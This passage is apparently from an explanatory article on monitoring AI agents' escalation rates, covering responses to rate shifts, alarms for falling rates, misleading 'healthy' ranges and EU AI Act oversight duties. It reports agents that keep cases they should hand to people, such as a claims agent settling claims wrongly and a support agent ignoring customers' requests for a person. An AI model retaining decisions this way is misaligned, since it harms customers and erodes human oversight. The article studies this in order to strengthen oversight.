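| Add reviewers | Cases have become harder, or reviewers are overloaded | It doesn't help with cases the agent keeps, and it can hide needless escalations |
| Retrain the agent | The cause is known and lies in the agent | It is slow, and the new version needs all the same checks |

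Keeping the new version and moving the threshold until the escalation rate returns to 12% wouldn't restore the old recall. In the earlier calibration test on 2,000 claims, a threshold of about 0.83 would produce that rate. But the agent would still keep about 160 claims that scored between 0.83 and 0.90, and it was right on only about 75% of them.

Mandatory review is more dependable because a rule such as "a person decides every claim above $20,000" doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. Reid and colleagues suggest automating low-risk, reversible actions and sending high-impact, irreversible, new or uncertain ones to people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft similarly told a US government consultation that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions, and interprets this as a sign that approving every action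 is already hard to sustain.

An insurer can combine only as many of these measures as its reviewers have time for. If it rolls back the agent and requires review of the 500 large claims that the agent settles each week, the queue could grow from 800 claims to 1,700. At six minutes each, that is 170 hours of work instead of 80. Turan describes oversight as a problem of allocating limited human attention. The insurer might therefore start by requiring review of only the largest of those 500 claims. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer in advance. If the queue exceeds it, the operator should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

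Retraining should come last because the right training depends on the cause. Rewarding accurate confidence could help an overconfident agent. If the reward for settling claims caused the problem, the insurer would also need to change that reward, or the next version may learn the same behaviour.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the people who oversee an agent not benefit when its output is approved. The same principle applies to whoever decides how to respond to a shift. A manager whose bonus depends on how many claims are settled without staff has a reason to see 8% as progress, so somebody else should decide whether to roll back.

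### Why falls need alarms

A rise in escalations tends to attract attention because the queue grows and reviewers complain, but people may still misread it. tianpan.co's *Escalation Rate Is the Eval Signal Your Offline Tests Missed* (2026) describes a 30% weekly increase that the operations team treats as a staffing question, while the AI team's tests show nothing wrong. A fall is easier to miss because the operations team has spare capacity, costs go down, and customers whose claims the agent should have escalated may not know anything went wrong.

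Salesforce found the problem with its 1% handoff rate by reading conversations. Staff had celebrated the rate, but when executive Bernard Slowey looked at what customers had experienced, he found the experience "was terrible", according to VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%*. Customers wanted a person, but the agent kept trying to help them itself. The company reported higher customer satisfaction after the rate rose to about 5%.

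The history of that rate is less clear than it seems from the story. In *Salesforce crosses 1 million Agentforce conversations*, Slowey gives a rate of 26% at launch, which the company had "driven" down to 5%. The 1% may have come between the two, or the figures may count different things. VentureBeat also reports that the agent resolved 84% of queries by itself. If that figure and the 5% have the same denominator, about 11% of queries were neither resolved nor handed over, and some of those customers may have given up.

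An alarm for falls in the escalation rate costs little. If claims are independent, a lower limit three standard errors below the usual rate gives a false alarm about once every 14 years on one weekly chart, or about twice a year across 30 charts, one for each type of claim. If each alarm leads to an audit of 300 claims at $5 each, a false alarm costs $1,500, while the claims agent's fall to 8% causes about $8,000 of errors in a week.

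The alarm should prompt someone to look at settled cases. AWS recommends having people review changes in an agent's behaviour and escalating security problems immediately, with separate queues so that minor alerts don't bury serious ones. An insurer could give priority to falls in the escalation rate for large claims. Both the operations team and the AI team should get the alert, because either team alone may assume an innocent explanation.

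### Is a rate between 8% and 20% healthy?

Some companies that sell agents or monitoring tools publish ranges for a normal escalation rate. FutureAGI's *What Is Agent Escalation?* puts the right rate for customer support in 2026 between 8% and 20%, and says that outside that range "something is wrong". It gives no data for these numbers. Decagon's *Escalation rate* considers anything under 20% healthy in many support settings, especially if customers are satisfied. 365agents' *Understanding AI Agent Analytics* calls a phone agent undertrained if its rate is above 40%.

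An escalation rate within the 8–20% band doesn't mean the claims agent is catching most of the claims that need a person. Its rate was 12% when it caught 75% of them and 8% when it caught 35%. Salesforce's 5% is below the band, although the company considered it an improvement on 1%. Two clinical agents in Chatrath and colleagues' tests needed review rates above the band, 30% and 39%, to reach 76% reliability.

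No single band can work because the share of cases that need a person, p, varies so much. An agent with perfect judgement would have an escalation rate of exactly p. For any other agent, p and the escalation rate E set upper limits on its recall and precision:

recall ≤ E / p and precision ≤ p / E

An agent's escalation rate can look healthy even when the agent escalates far too many or too few cases. If 2% of the requests to a password-reset agent need a person and the agent escalates 8%, at least three-quarters of its escalations are needless. If 30% of an agent's cases need a person, as might happen with complex medical claims, and the agent escalates 20%, it misses at least a third of the cases that need one.

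The unit used to measure escalation also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. On a 40-step task, such a system would involve people several times, so its escalation rate per task could be close to 100% by design. MetaCTO's *How We Decide When an Agent Hands Off to a Human* points out that Salesforce's published figures, with seven in ten chats resolved without a person and 32% escalated, have different denominators. It also argues that escalation rates of 60% in one workflow and 8% in another can be a good sign, because similar rates for every type of task often mean the operator has set one confidence threshold for everything.

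FutureAGI agrees that the right rate depends on the type of request. Under its default policy, an agent never escalates simple questions that the documentation answers, and always escalates refunds over a cap and safety-critical medical or legal requests. An operator could follow that policy perfectly and have almost any overall rate, depending on the mix of requests.

A rate inside the band can also make a doubtful change look like a success. FutureAGI describes a financial support agent that escalated 38% of conversations. An automated evaluator classified 41% of those escalations as unnecessary. After the operator tightened the prompt, the rate fell to 19%, which is inside the band. But removing every unnecessary escalation would have lowered it only to about 22%. Unless the caseload also changed, at least three percentage points of the fall came from escalations that the evaluator had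 classified as justified. The task completion rate stayed at 86%, but that doesn't show how many of the conversations the agent stopped escalating needed a person.

An operator can still reasonably use general ranges to decide whether a new agent with no history needs a closer look. Once the operator has a few weeks of data and a first audit, the agent's own past rate for each type of case is a better comparison. Decagon's advice to read the rate alongside customer satisfaction is also useful because a low rate with unhappy customers may mean the agent is keeping cases it should hand over.

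### Guidance and law in late 2026

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the difficulties that practitioners and researchers report. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants said there were no standards to judge their monitoring against, and that it was often unclear what to measure or what to do after detecting an anomaly. The report describes these gaps but doesn't set requirements, so an operator can't take an alarm limit or a response plan from it.

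The Partnership on AI report and Reid and colleagues' framework, which Australia's industry department commissioned, are also voluntary. The Australian framework is more specific about escalation. It recommends tracking the escalation rate together with the age of the queue, the time reviewers spend on each approval, how often they override the agent and the share of seeded errors they catch. It also suggests reserving some decisions for people so they keep the skills to oversee the rest.

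The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but most of the relevant rules don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rules on human oversight, and its *Article 26* page covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. Article 72, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires providers to monitor systems after releasing them.

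| Article | Who must act | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Providers | Design the system so that people can detect anomalies, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs for at least six months, and report and suspend it if it may present a risk | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
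| 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan | August 2, 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later dates and took effect on July 27, 2026. The 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and the 2028 date is for AI in certain regulated products. The regulation didn't postpone Article 72. But under Article 72, providers check compliance with requirements that were postponed, so its practical effect before those dates is uncertain. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template.

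The claims agent may not count as high-risk. In its summary of the Act, VDE, a German technology association, mentions insurers' use of AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, which doesn't obviously include settling household claims. Insurers that use a high-risk system may be able to meet Article 26's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law. Systems already in service when the postponed rules begin to apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so an operator planning a major model update should check whether it would end the exemption.

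None of the three articles sets an acceptable escalation rate. If Article 26 did apply to the insurer, the company would have to decide whether 21 missed escalations in 300 claims were reason to think the system presented a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If so, it would have to inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend the system. Keeping logs for the six-month minimum would let the company compare the weeks before and after a recent update, but it would need to keep them longer to compare this year's storm season with last year's.
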